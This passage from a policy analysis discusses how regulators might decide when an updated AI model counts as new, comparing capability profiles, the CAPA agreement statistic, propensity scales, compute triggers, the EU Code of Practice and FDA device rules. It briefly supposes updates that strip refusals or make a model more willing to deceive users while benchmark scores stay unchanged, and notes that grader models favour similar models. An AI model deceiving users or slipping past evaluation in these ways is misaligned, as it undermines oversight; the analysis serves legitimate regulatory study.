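Suppose an original model has levels of 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 and 3.5 in the four domains, in the order listed above. Version A gains 0.1 in each of the first three and 0.8 in reasoning, while version B gains 0.3 in all four. B has changed more by summed distance (4 × 0.3 = 1.2, against 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.1 for A), but A has changed more by largest single distance (0.8, against 0.3 for B). A regulator who set a limit of 1.15 on the summed distance would therefore call B a new model and A the old one, while a limit of 0.5 on the largest single distance would give the opposite result. Both versions are modest updates by historical standards, since the reported averages for GPT-4o and o1 imply a summed distance of at least 5.7 over four domains.

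Pacchiardi and colleagues choose the summed distance because it counts changes in every domain and adds up over successive updates. Suppose one update raises a model's attention level by 0.4 and the next raises its reasoning level by 0.4. The summed distance from the original is 0.4 after the first update and 0.8 after the second, while the largest single distance stays at 0.4. A developer therefore cannot hide a gradual change by spreading it over several domains, and can keep a running total much as it would for FLOP. The total is accurate only if no update reverses an earlier one. If the second update had instead reversed the first, the running total would still be 0.8, although the model would be back at its original levels.

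But a safety evaluator would arguably want to look first at version A's sharp gain in reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the largest single distance is useful for making sure that no one capability moves past a limit. A regulator could adopt both measures and act when a model exceeds the limit on either.

### Comparing the answers themselves

To compare individual answers, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a statistic called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It was introduced for a different purpose in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Developers increasingly use one model to grade or train another, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues wanted to know whether the two make the same mistakes.

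Simply counting shared answers would be misleading, because accurate models agree a great deal by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on about 81 percent of questions. CAPA therefore measures how much two models agree beyond chance, as a share of the most they could:

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the average chance, over all the questions in a multiple-choice test, that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, evaluators multiply the first model's probability for an option, *p*₁, by the second model's, *p*₂, and add up the products over all the options. They then average these sums over all the questions.

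The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach:

*c*_exp = *P*₁ × *P*₂ + (1 − *P*₁) × (1 − *P*₂) × *w*

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option. If a question has *k* options, *k* − 1 of them are wrong, and *w* is the average of 1/(*k* − 1) over all the questions. The first product covers agreement on right answers. The second covers agreement on wrong ones, on the assumption that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. (Pacchiardi and colleagues print the denominator of this last term slightly differently, apparently by mistake.)

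When the probabilities are not available, evaluators can use a discrete version, which gives a probability of 1 to the answer each model chose and 0 to the rest. *P*₁ and *P*₂ are then simply the two accuracies. Take two versions of a model that are each 80 percent accurate on four-option questions and choose the same option 90 percent of the time. With three wrong options per question, *w* is 1/3, and

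*c*_exp = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.653

CAPA = (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

A value of 1 would mean identical answers, and 0 would mean no more agreement than between unrelated models. Anyone who compared only the two scores, both 80 percent, would see no change, although one answer in ten is different. Two versions with these scores could differ far more. If they made their mistakes on entirely different questions, they would agree on only 60 percent of answers, and CAPA would be about −0.15.

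CAPA improves on an older measure, error consistency, which only records whether both models were right or both were wrong. By that measure, two models that get every question wrong in different ways agree perfectly. CAPA's use of probabilities also helps with near-ties. If a model's probabilities for two options shift from 49 and 51 percent to 51 and 49, its chosen answer flips even though the model has hardly changed.

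The full version of CAPA uses the models' probabilities, which makes it harder to use for detecting change because a model can score well below 1 against an exact copy of itself. Suppose that a model gives 70 percent to its favorite option and 10 percent to each of the other three, and that its favorite is right on 80 percent of questions. Its observed agreement with the copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Its average probability for the correct option is 0.58, so the expected agreement is about 0.395 and CAPA is about 0.21. The discrete version gives 1 for the same comparison. A regulator who declared a model new whenever its full CAPA fell below, say, 0.5 would classify this unchanged model as new. Any threshold on the full version would have to be set relative to the original model's score against itself.

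Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study the question it was built for, whether models favor similar models when grading. They had nine models grade other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, and found that graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and some of the effect remained after the researchers accounted for the graded models' accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues take findings like this as evidence that agreement on test questions reflects broader behavior. The findings show that CAPA captures a real similarity between models, but they do not show that a fall in CAPA between two versions of one model predicts a change in risk.

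### Why the authors prefer profiles

The two approaches can disagree in both directions. The versions that agreed on only 60 percent of questions could have identical capability profiles if each solved the same share of questions at every level of difficulty. Conversely, if a tenth of a test's questions are at the hardest level, a model that goes from solving a fifth of those to solving four fifths may have risen sharply in capability, even though only 6 percent of its answers have changed.

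Pacchiardi and colleagues favor capability profiles, mainly because the AI Act concerns models that handle a wide range of tasks. The results of answer-by-answer comparison depend heavily on the choice of questions. A narrow set would not represent the model's behavior as a whole, and a set broad enough to do so would be impractically large. Profiles depend less on the particular benchmark, and Zhou and colleagues found that demand levels help to predict a model's performance on new tasks. Using profiles would also save work for a regulator who adopted Burden and colleagues' method for deciding which models are general-purpose, because the regulator would already have them.

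They accept that a model which improves at only a few specific tasks would not count as new. That is a defensible rule about legal identity but a poor one for deciding when to reassess, because the few tasks might include finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory procedure. An average over four broad domains could easily miss such a gain. For narrow changes, the alternative, based on Pacchiardi and colleagues' own study, is to compare answers on a small set of questions from the field that matters.

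### Why the study sets no threshold

Any measure a regulator chooses needs a threshold, because even an unchanged model may give different answers from one run to the next. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to policymakers. They add that choosing one may require data they did not have on how many altered models would count as new under each possible threshold.

Burden and colleagues tried several formulas for averaging scores across domains to decide which models count as general-purpose. The results depended heavily on the threshold and little on the formula. With a cutoff at an average of 4.0, GPT-4o would fall just short at 3.90, while a distilled model from DeepSeek with only 14 billion parameters would qualify at 4.13. They warn that small differences near the cutoff are hard to handle fairly and that developers might exploit them.

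Nobody appears to have settled the matter since. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, published in March 2026, lists how much change makes a new model as an open question. Without a threshold, evaluators can use profile distances to rank updates but not to decide whether any one of them makes a new model. The compute rule has an advantage here because a firm can at least calculate its threshold, one third of the original FLOP.

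### An experiment to test the proxies

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that direct measurement may be moderately burdensome, which is why they would accept input criteria that had proved themselves. They give a protocol for finding out which ones do, to be carried out separately for each method of alteration:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the alteration, such as compute, the number of examples or the number of weights changed.
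2. Design experiments that vary those quantities systematically.
3. Apply the alterations to a set of models.
4. Measure the difference in capability profile between each original and its altered versions.
5. If one or more of the quantities predict that difference well enough, set a threshold on them that corresponds to the threshold on the profile difference.

Methods need separate treatment because they differ in efficiency, so the same number of FLOP may produce different amounts of change. The paper suggests that regulators start with the few methods that account for most altered models, which it says are probably distillation, quantization and fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation.

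In their worked example, quantization, researchers would store the weights of several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision, test every version, and see whether the number of bits predicts the loss of capability. The models they name are GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, all small and old. The weakest model that Burden and colleagues tested, OpenAI's Babbage-002, averaged only 0.57 on the scale, and a model that starts so low has little room to get measurably worse. Results from such models might not carry over to the systems regulators worry about most.

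The study describes this experiment but does not report having run it. It also does not define how much predictive power is enough at the fifth step, which would require weighing two kinds of error. A proxy could be right on average and still fail badly for a few unusual updates. The protocol is still a fair way to settle part of the dispute between input and output criteria, because it states in advance what evidence would justify a compute threshold. If the proxies fail, regulators have to test models directly. Even if the proxies succeed, the result applies only to changes in capability, because the fourth step measures nothing else.

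### What a capability profile leaves out

If a developer fine-tunes away a model's refusals, the model becomes more dangerous, but its levels in all four domains stay the same, so the summed distance is zero. CAPA would probably stay high unless the test included requests that the original model would have refused.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile to the capability profile, and three of the four have since worked on the problem with others. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) observe that more capability generally helps with a task, while a propensity can do harm by being too strong or too weak. They give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a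 reckless one takes the $500 gamble, so only a model in between chooses well.

They express this as a band of suitable propensities for each question:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) × σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

θ is the model's propensity, on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to +3. The lower and upper ends of the band are *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ, *a* sets how steeply success falls off outside the band, and *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Evaluators record which questions a model gets right, then find the θ that best fits the pattern.

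The researchers instructed 12 models to behave with varying degrees of caution, sociability and other traits, and in most cases the estimated propensity closely followed the instruction. Without instructions, models differed considerably, even within one family. On the risk scale, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 (extremely reckless) and Llama 3.3 scored 0.78 (slightly cautious). A customer who replaced one with the other might notice that difference sooner than a small change in reasoning.

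Taking propensities into account has so far brought only a modest practical gain. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, first from the capabilities each question demands and then from capabilities and propensities together. On benchmarks the program had not seen, adding propensities raised its accuracy by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, it made no significant difference. The benchmarks were mostly exam-style tests, where propensities probably matter least. The researchers expect propensities to matter more when models carry out long tasks or deal with people.

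Their four propensities were a preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and the habit of answering without enough knowledge. In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released scoring guides and 8,376 test questions for 28 propensities, including the need for power and Machiavellianism, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. To check the questions, they had a second language model judge the suitable band for each one. Its judgment matched the intended band exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 percent. This agreement is encouraging for rough work but too loose to detect a small shift. The check did not measure the propensities of any AI system, and none of the 28 scales covers willingness to help with a dangerous request.

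So evaluators cannot yet add a well-tested propensity profile to the capability profile and compute a single distance from both. Even with better scales, they would have to decide how many points of recklessness equal one point of reasoning, and no experiment can settle that. But they can track particular behaviors one at a time, as with the urgent-care recommendations. A developer needs no theory of propensity to measure how often each version refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests. It does have to choose the behaviors beforehand, and emergent misalignment may appear in behaviors it did not think to test.

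### A large difference need not be a dangerous one

Even a perfect measure of distance would not show whether the change is for the worse. Gains and losses of the same size count equally in the summed distance, and so do all domains. A regulator mainly interested in safety might prefer to ask whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, a level of ability chosen in advance as the point where stronger protection is needed.

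To compare the two rules, suppose evaluators have set such a threshold at level 4.0 in quantitative and logical reasoning. (A real threshold would more likely concern a specific task, such as breaking into a protected network unaided.) Versions A and B are the ones described earlier, and version C is a compressed model whose level has dropped by 0.5 in every domain.

| Version | Reasoning level | Summed distance | Largest single distance | Crosses 4.0 in reasoning? |
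|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | – | – | – |
| A | 4.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| B | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | No |
| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | No |

The summed distance ranks C first and A last, although A is the only version to cross the threshold and C is weaker than the original in every domain. The largest single distance does better here because the dangerous change is concentrated in one domain. It would not help if the original model were already at 3.95, because a gain of only 0.05 could then cross the threshold.

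European product law already uses a more direct test of danger. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the EU's Machinery Regulation treats a change the manufacturer did not plan as substantial if it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. Removing one guard from a press would probably be a substantial modification, while repainting the press and replacing its control panel may not be, even if that changes most of what an operator sees.

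Danger thresholds have weaknesses that distances avoid. Evaluators can set a threshold only for a hazard they have thought of and know how to test, whereas a broad profile may reveal a jump in something nobody had listed as dangerous. If the threshold is 4.0, a developer could also raise a model's level from 3.5 to 3.9 over several updates without triggering it, then cross it with an update that looks trivial. Near the threshold, measurement errors may decide the result, and it is hard to work out how many questions a test needs to rule them out. Above the threshold, further gains don't change the result, even though the risk may keep growing.

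Which rule is better depends on the decision. A hospital that has built its software on version C has good reason to care about a large loss of ability, whether or not the loss is dangerous. A distance is a reasonable basis for warning the hospital and for investigating further, but it is nearly irrelevant to a decision about release.

The Machinery Regulation's wording avoids some of the problems of fixed thresholds because it covers any increase in an existing risk, not only one that crosses a threshold. Applied to AI models, it would cover the slow climb from 3.5 to 3.9 if higher ability meant higher risk. But it would also require someone to estimate the risk before and after every update, which is most of the work a trigger should save.

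## Combined rules: inputs trigger a test, results decide

A combined rule avoids most of that work. Evaluators use facts about an update's training to decide whether to examine it, and what the developer must do next depends on what they find. Heim and Koessler proposed the same division for new models, with compute as an initial filter. For updates, the rule could require a short set of tests for any update above a certain size, and a full assessment if a result is worrying.

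Under a combined rule, a FLOP count only has to bring most of the dangerous updates to an evaluator's attention, which it can do even though it is a poor guide to how dangerous each one is. Tests are a better guide, but a developer in a hurry to release may put them off or decide they are unnecessary. A trigger written down in advance removes that choice, and an auditor can check the training records to see whether the developer acted on it. If a large update turns out to have changed nothing important, the developer has lost a day or two to testing instead of a month.

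The trigger is the weak point of a combined rule, because nobody tests an update that doesn't set it off. How much this matters depends on how the rule combines the trigger and the test.

### A screening example with invented figures

Suppose again that a developer ships 100 updates, 5 of which are risky. A compute trigger sends the 10 largest updates straight to a full assessment, which catches 2 of the risky ones. Evaluators run a short automated test on the other 90. The test flags 11 of them for full assessment, including 2 of the 3 remaining risky updates.

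| Rule | Full assessments | Risky updates caught | Risky updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger alone | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Compute trigger, then a short test on the rest | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Full assessment of every update | 100 | 5 | 0 |

The short test doubles the number of risky updates caught but requires 11 more full assessments. If a full assessment takes 20 working days and a short test half a day, the combined rule takes 465 days of evaluation, compared with 200 for the compute trigger alone and 2,000 for fully assessing every update. An update that passes both stages still has a 1 in 79 chance of being risky, compared with 1 in 20 for an update picked at random.

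The result would be much worse if the developer used the short test only on the 10 large updates, to decide which of them needed a full assessment. That would save some work, but the developer could catch at most 2 of the 5 risky updates, however good the test was. A trigger that determines which updates get tested therefore has to be broad, unless the updates it excludes are still checked in some way.

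The short test might do nearly as well without the compute trigger. It flagged 9 of the 87 harmless updates and two thirds of the risky updates it was run on. At those rates, running it on all 100 updates would lead to about 13 full assessments and an expected 1.7 missed risky updates. The compute trigger adds about 8 assessments and reduces the expected misses to 1. That is roughly 12 extra assessments for each additional risky update caught, about the same ratio as for the broad rule in the first section.

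The example also favors the rule by assuming that a full assessment always detects a risky update. The risky update that the rule missed used little compute and looked normal on the short test, so more short tests of the same kind would probably miss it again.

### The EU Code of Practice step by step

The Code of Practice follows this pattern for models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, signatories must describe and justify the "trigger points" at which they will run lighter evaluations. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute a model uses when it runs, or affordances, which are things a model's setup allows it to do, such as use a web browser or control a machine. The lighter evaluations may be automatic and do not have to meet the Code's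 standards for full ones.

Those standards require evaluators to work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the misusers they have in mind would. Qualified outsiders normally have to run evaluations too, and under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. No company could do this for every small update, which is the practical reason for a lighter stage.

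The signatory either just broadens its tests or carries out the full process of identifying the systemic risks, analyzing each one, and deciding whether they are acceptable. Which it does depends on the results of the lighter evaluations, reports of serious incidents, and its monitoring of the model after release.

Material changes that require a full process include changes in affordances, capabilities and propensities. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the process before release. If it discovers a problem after release, for example because users have found that extra thinking time makes the model much better at hacking, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it.

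The imagined company from the first section, with its 2 percent update for programming and medical questions, might have set a trigger point after every phase of post-training. Suppose the model's success rate on the automatic hacking test has risen from 40 to 52 percent. The company now has grounds to carry out the full process before release. It could perhaps reuse most of its earlier work on manipulation, but probably not its work on biological weapons, because the model now answers medical questions it used to refuse.

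Scheduled reports cover changes that no trigger detects. Signatories must give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, based on a new run of the full process. They can skip it if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. The European Commission's text also requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year, checking both whether the procedures are still adequate and whether the company has followed them. Reviewers should discover a badly chosen trigger point if they look for evidence of what it missed.

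The Code sets no figure for any trigger point and does not define "materially". A signatory that tests only programming and biology at its trigger points will rarely find reasonable grounds to suspect a change in, say, the model's honesty. The signatory also decides how much risk is acceptable, but CSET (2025) considers it critical that the signatory must set its criteria beforehand and cannot relax them when a release is due.

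The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warn that hundreds of models may exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years. They urge the Commission to raise the threshold, explore criteria based on capabilities, or let developers contest the presumption quickly. So they doubted that a compute threshold could keep selecting the right models, even in a process where test results decide the outcome.

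### When an update is "similarly safe or safer"

The Code also has a way to spare signatories some of the work on harmless updates. For any given risk, a signatory may compare the new version with a "safe reference model". The reference must have come through the full process with an acceptable result, or have reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The signatory must also know the reference well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new version qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets these conditions:

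- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new version could cause the harm.
- On short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new version scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it has grown.

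Version C from the previous section, the compressed model that had lost half a level in every domain, would probably qualify, as long as compression had not weakened its refusals. Version A would not, because of its jump in reasoning. When a version qualifies for a risk, the signatory does not have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the version qualifies for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates.

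This is an output criterion, since the amount of compute used for the new version doesn't matter. But the signatory has to measure only capabilities. For propensities, it just has to consider differences that it knows about or has grounds to suspect. Fine-tuning that left every benchmark score the same but made the model more willing to deceive its users would pass, unless someone had tested for deception.

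The requirement that a reference model has completed the full process offers some protection against gradual change. Suppose each of ten updates raises a model's hacking score by half a point, which is within the margin of error. A developer that compares each version only with the one before will never see a change larger than that margin, but comparing the tenth version with the last fully assessed one shows a gain of 5 points. The Code appears to require the second comparison, because it is not clear that a version that skipped part of the process has completed it, though the wording is somewhat ambiguous. If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

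Signatories must explain their use of this relief to the AI Office. The public may never see the explanation, and CSET criticizes the Code for letting signatories publish so little. So outsiders cannot easily tell whether signatories apply the relief only to trivial updates or also to larger ones.

### Trigger points in developers' own policies

Developers used triggers of this kind before the Code existed. Early safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for new tests whenever "effective compute" grew by a set multiple, and some also set a maximum number of months between tests to allow for progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer that uses three times as much compute, with methods that are three times as efficient, increases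 its effective compute ninefold.

The adjustment makes a compute trigger fairer, because a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training more efficiently. It also makes the figure harder to establish, because the only way to express a better method as a multiple of compute is to compare how models perform with and without it. Average error on general text is a reasonably stable basis for that comparison in pre-training, but the same post-training technique may be equivalent to a twentyfold increase in compute on programming problems and make no difference on translation. An effective-compute trigger for updates therefore depends on test results and loses much of the simplicity that made compute attractive. A limit in months avoids this problem and also covers better prompts and tools, which use no training compute.

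METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, shows what a policy written for the Code might look like in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its hypothetical developer runs lighter tests:

- at each doubling of effective compute
- after each phase of post-training
- before giving more of its teams access to the model
- before giving the model new tools or using it for significant internal operations
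- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

A full assessment follows any material change.

The doubling rule would rarely trigger a test for ordinary updates. If each update added 2 percent to a model's effective compute, the developer could ship about 35 of them before the total doubled. The rule suits a long pre-training run, where it triggers a few tests along the way. For updates, it is more useful to test after every post-training phase, however small. This requires more testing, but it doesn't rely on the size of an update to predict its effect.

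METR offers the document as an illustration, not necessarily as its view of an ideal policy. The Code requires a justification for the trigger points, which the document leaves blank for the developer to fill in. A convincing justification would need evidence that updates between the trigger points rarely change anything important.

Anthropic has since moved toward a different kind of policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced it with a third version in February 2026 and last revised that version in July. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which cover its models' capabilities at the time of publication, the ways the models might cause catastrophe and the safeguards in place. The first report assesses the catastrophic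 risk from the company's AI systems as a group.

Assessing the models together makes it less important to decide which update creates a new model. It can also detect risks that build up over several releases. One of the policy's thresholds, a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due to the automation of research, would be hard to attribute to any single update. But a report describes the models on a particular date. If an update is released a week later, the important question is what would prompt the company to revise the report.

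Anthropic gives two reasons for the new approach. The first is that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development. The second, which has more to do with triggers, is that Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and it concedes that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good one.

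That weakens the second half of a combined rule. If nobody can say beforehand which results would matter, a trigger can still start an assessment, but the results cannot settle it without further judgment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the reports also let Anthropic signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi sees flexibility as the policy's basic principle and accuses the company of breaking promises that people had relied on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments but notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy.

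In a footnote to its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic suggests that a single analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer would not need a new analysis for each release. This would suit companies that ship updates every week. An update that fell outside the category would then trigger a new analysis, so the category's limits would have to be precise enough for an outsider to tell when an update had crossed them.

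### A combined rule for downstream modifiers

The Code applies to companies already responsible for a model. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes a combined rule to decide who becomes responsible when a company modifies someone else's model. They considered treating every round of fine-tuning as significant unless tests showed otherwise, which fits the AI Act's focus on risk but would overburden small firms. Relying on the one-third rule alone would be simple but would miss small changes with serious effects.

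Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. The scan is based on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product might fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice. The modifier would normally become a provider if either its compute or the scan indicated a significant change. Hacker and Holweg consider a threshold as high as one third justifiable if the scan always accompanies it.

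Their examples show why they want both. A firm that fine-tunes a model on carefully selected industrial data would usually not become its provider, but a firm that fine-tunes it on even a little hate speech would. The scan also covers changes that involve no training, for which a FLOP count would be zero. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive raises few concerns, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency could raise major ones.

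However, in a consequence scan, the reviewer predicts what the modified model will do from the data, the purpose and the setting. The basic rule therefore combines a numerical and a qualitative judgment about inputs, and may not involve running the model. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to trust small compute figures, but a reviewer who reads the training data may fail to foresee it too. Hacker and Holweg partly address this by expecting further tests in some cases, particularly after reinforcement learning based on human or AI feedback. If there is no evidence that the risks are stable, they would treat the modifier as a provider.

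Trade-offs between risks are another difficulty. Hacker and Holweg call a modification substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk. But they make an exception for a modification that reduces several risks and increases only one, provided that the reduced risks matter most for the system's purpose. This exception works for a tool that does one job, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose that determines which risks matter most. Someone modifying such a model could therefore argue that greater fairness and accuracy outweigh a little more help with weapons.

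Their most practical suggestion is to keep a copy of the original model. When the modified model produces something harmful, testers can give the same input to both. If only the modified model's output is harmful, the modification is probably the cause. This comparison helps assign blame afterward, and running it before release would provide the measurement that a scan lacks.

### "Substantial modification" and changes planned in advance

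The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, which Pacchiardi and colleagues considered borrowing, is also a combined test. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change, whatever its size, is a substantial modification only if the assessment did not cover it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. Anyone else who makes such a change becomes the provider.

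Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that keep learning after their release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. (Medical-device regulators have a similar arrangement.)

A vendor of recruitment software might declare, for example, that it will retrain the system every year on the latest applications, and that error rates for older and younger applicants will stay within 2 percentage points of each other. If retraining leaves a gap of 3 points, the result falls outside the plan, even if the vendor used exactly the data and method it declared. A good plan limits both what the provider does and the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues saw no way to guarantee such limits in advance for general-purpose models, but a vendor with a narrower product can at least measure the result each time and stop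 if it exceeds the limit.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes the difficult cases. A retailer that starts using its recruitment software to judge existing employees for promotion, with new data and a tool that analyzes video, has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer has made one if it only lowers the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. It can do this in the vendor's settings, without changing any code or training data, but different people will get interviews. It is also unclear whether the vendor makes a substantial modification when it replaces the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer one.

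A planned change to one system can cause problems in others that rely on it. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its scores to two others, which advise on anesthesia and monitor for complications. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the other two systems were built around the old scores and may now raise alarms too late. The combination may therefore be less safe even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

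Providers can also choose how much to declare. A broad assessment costs more at the start but spares them new ones later, so they have an incentive to describe future changes as loosely as the assessor will allow. CERRE recommends official lists of changes that do and do not count, along with performance thresholds where feasible. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines. They are less urgent now that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028.

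General-purpose models have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. The nearest equivalent is the Code of Practice's requirement that the Model Report outline how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code contains no exemption for changes announced this way. The AI Office learns from the forecast what to expect, but the signatory still has to assess any material change before releasing it.

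### When the law leaves the word undefined

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047. Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough for a new report.

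Letting each developer write its own definition has some advantages. Legislators don't have to choose a figure that may soon be out of date, and developers know their own models best. Readers can also hold a company to the definition it has published. But two companies could treat identical updates differently. Suppose an update uses 3 percent of the original compute and raises a model's hacking score by 8 points. A company that sets its threshold at 10 percent of compute would publish nothing, while one that sets it at a gain of 5 points would have to publish a report. Each could defend its rule, and the company with the looser one would save time and avoid awkward questions.

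OpenAI showed how much discretion a developer has when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. It published no system card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's safety tests, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The argument has some force, because a weaker model may add little danger if the company already offers a more capable one and has assessed it thoroughly. The Code's relief for similarly safe models rests on the same reasoning.

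But whether an update needs assessment depends on what has changed since the version people were using before, not on how the model compares with the best models available. A model can be well behind the frontier and still differ from its predecessor in ways that matter to its users, such as how readily it refuses dangerous requests. The Code's test would at least have required OpenAI to name a reference model, compare benchmark scores and give its reasons to the AI Office. GPT-4.1 came out three months before the Code. Models released before the Code can serve as safe references without having gone through the full process, so OpenAI could in principle judge a later update against GPT-4.1.

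## How drug and device regulators judge a product after its process changes

California has left developers to decide which modifications are substantial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similarly open-ended rule for medical devices, but since 1997 it has published guidance on how to apply it. Regulators of biological medicines use another method, which relies mainly on laboratory measurements.

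### When a changed device needs new clearance

A manufacturer usually needs 510(k) clearance before selling a medium-risk medical device in the United States. To get it, the manufacturer must show the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, meaning about as safe and effective.

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), governs when manufacturers must apply for new clearance after changing a cleared device. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) quotes the regulation. A manufacturer needs new clearance for any major change in the device's intended use, and for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, material, chemical composition, energy source or manufacturing process.

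The legal test therefore concerns an outcome, but its examples are all inputs. A company that switches to a new plastic for a catheter must work out how the plastic could affect patients, and its duty to apply doesn't depend on finding actual harm. A company that changes a device to significantly improve patients' results probably also needs new clearance for that reason alone.

The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes disagree about what "major" and "significant" mean. It still prefers these terms to a fixed list of changes because it values the flexibility.

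To decide whether a change needs review, the manufacturer first analyzes how it might affect risk, then runs its routine tests. If the analysis indicates that the change could matter, the manufacturer must apply for review even if every test goes well. If the analysis indicates that it could not, the manufacturer must reconsider when a test gives an unexpected result. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that had trained a model on virology methods would have to reassess it even if its biology score had stayed the same.

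A company compares each changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, even if it has shipped other versions since. It may make many small changes without applying, but it has to submit them once their combined effect could be significant. It must also record the changes that needed no review and show FDA investigators the records on request. Comparing against the last cleared version protects against gradual drift, as a fixed reference model does under the EU's Code of Practice.

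### The questions for a software change

The 2017 guidance, which the FDA still listed as final in June 2026, gives manufacturers a flowchart to work through. The guidance isn't binding, but the regulation it is based on is.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? | Record it | Continue |
| Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? | Record it | Continue |
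| Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control? | Apply | Continue |
| Does it create or require a new or altered safeguard against significant harm? | Apply | Continue |
| Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | Apply | Record it |

These are likely answers, not automatic ones. "Significant harm" means death, permanent impairment, or an injury that needs professional medical care.

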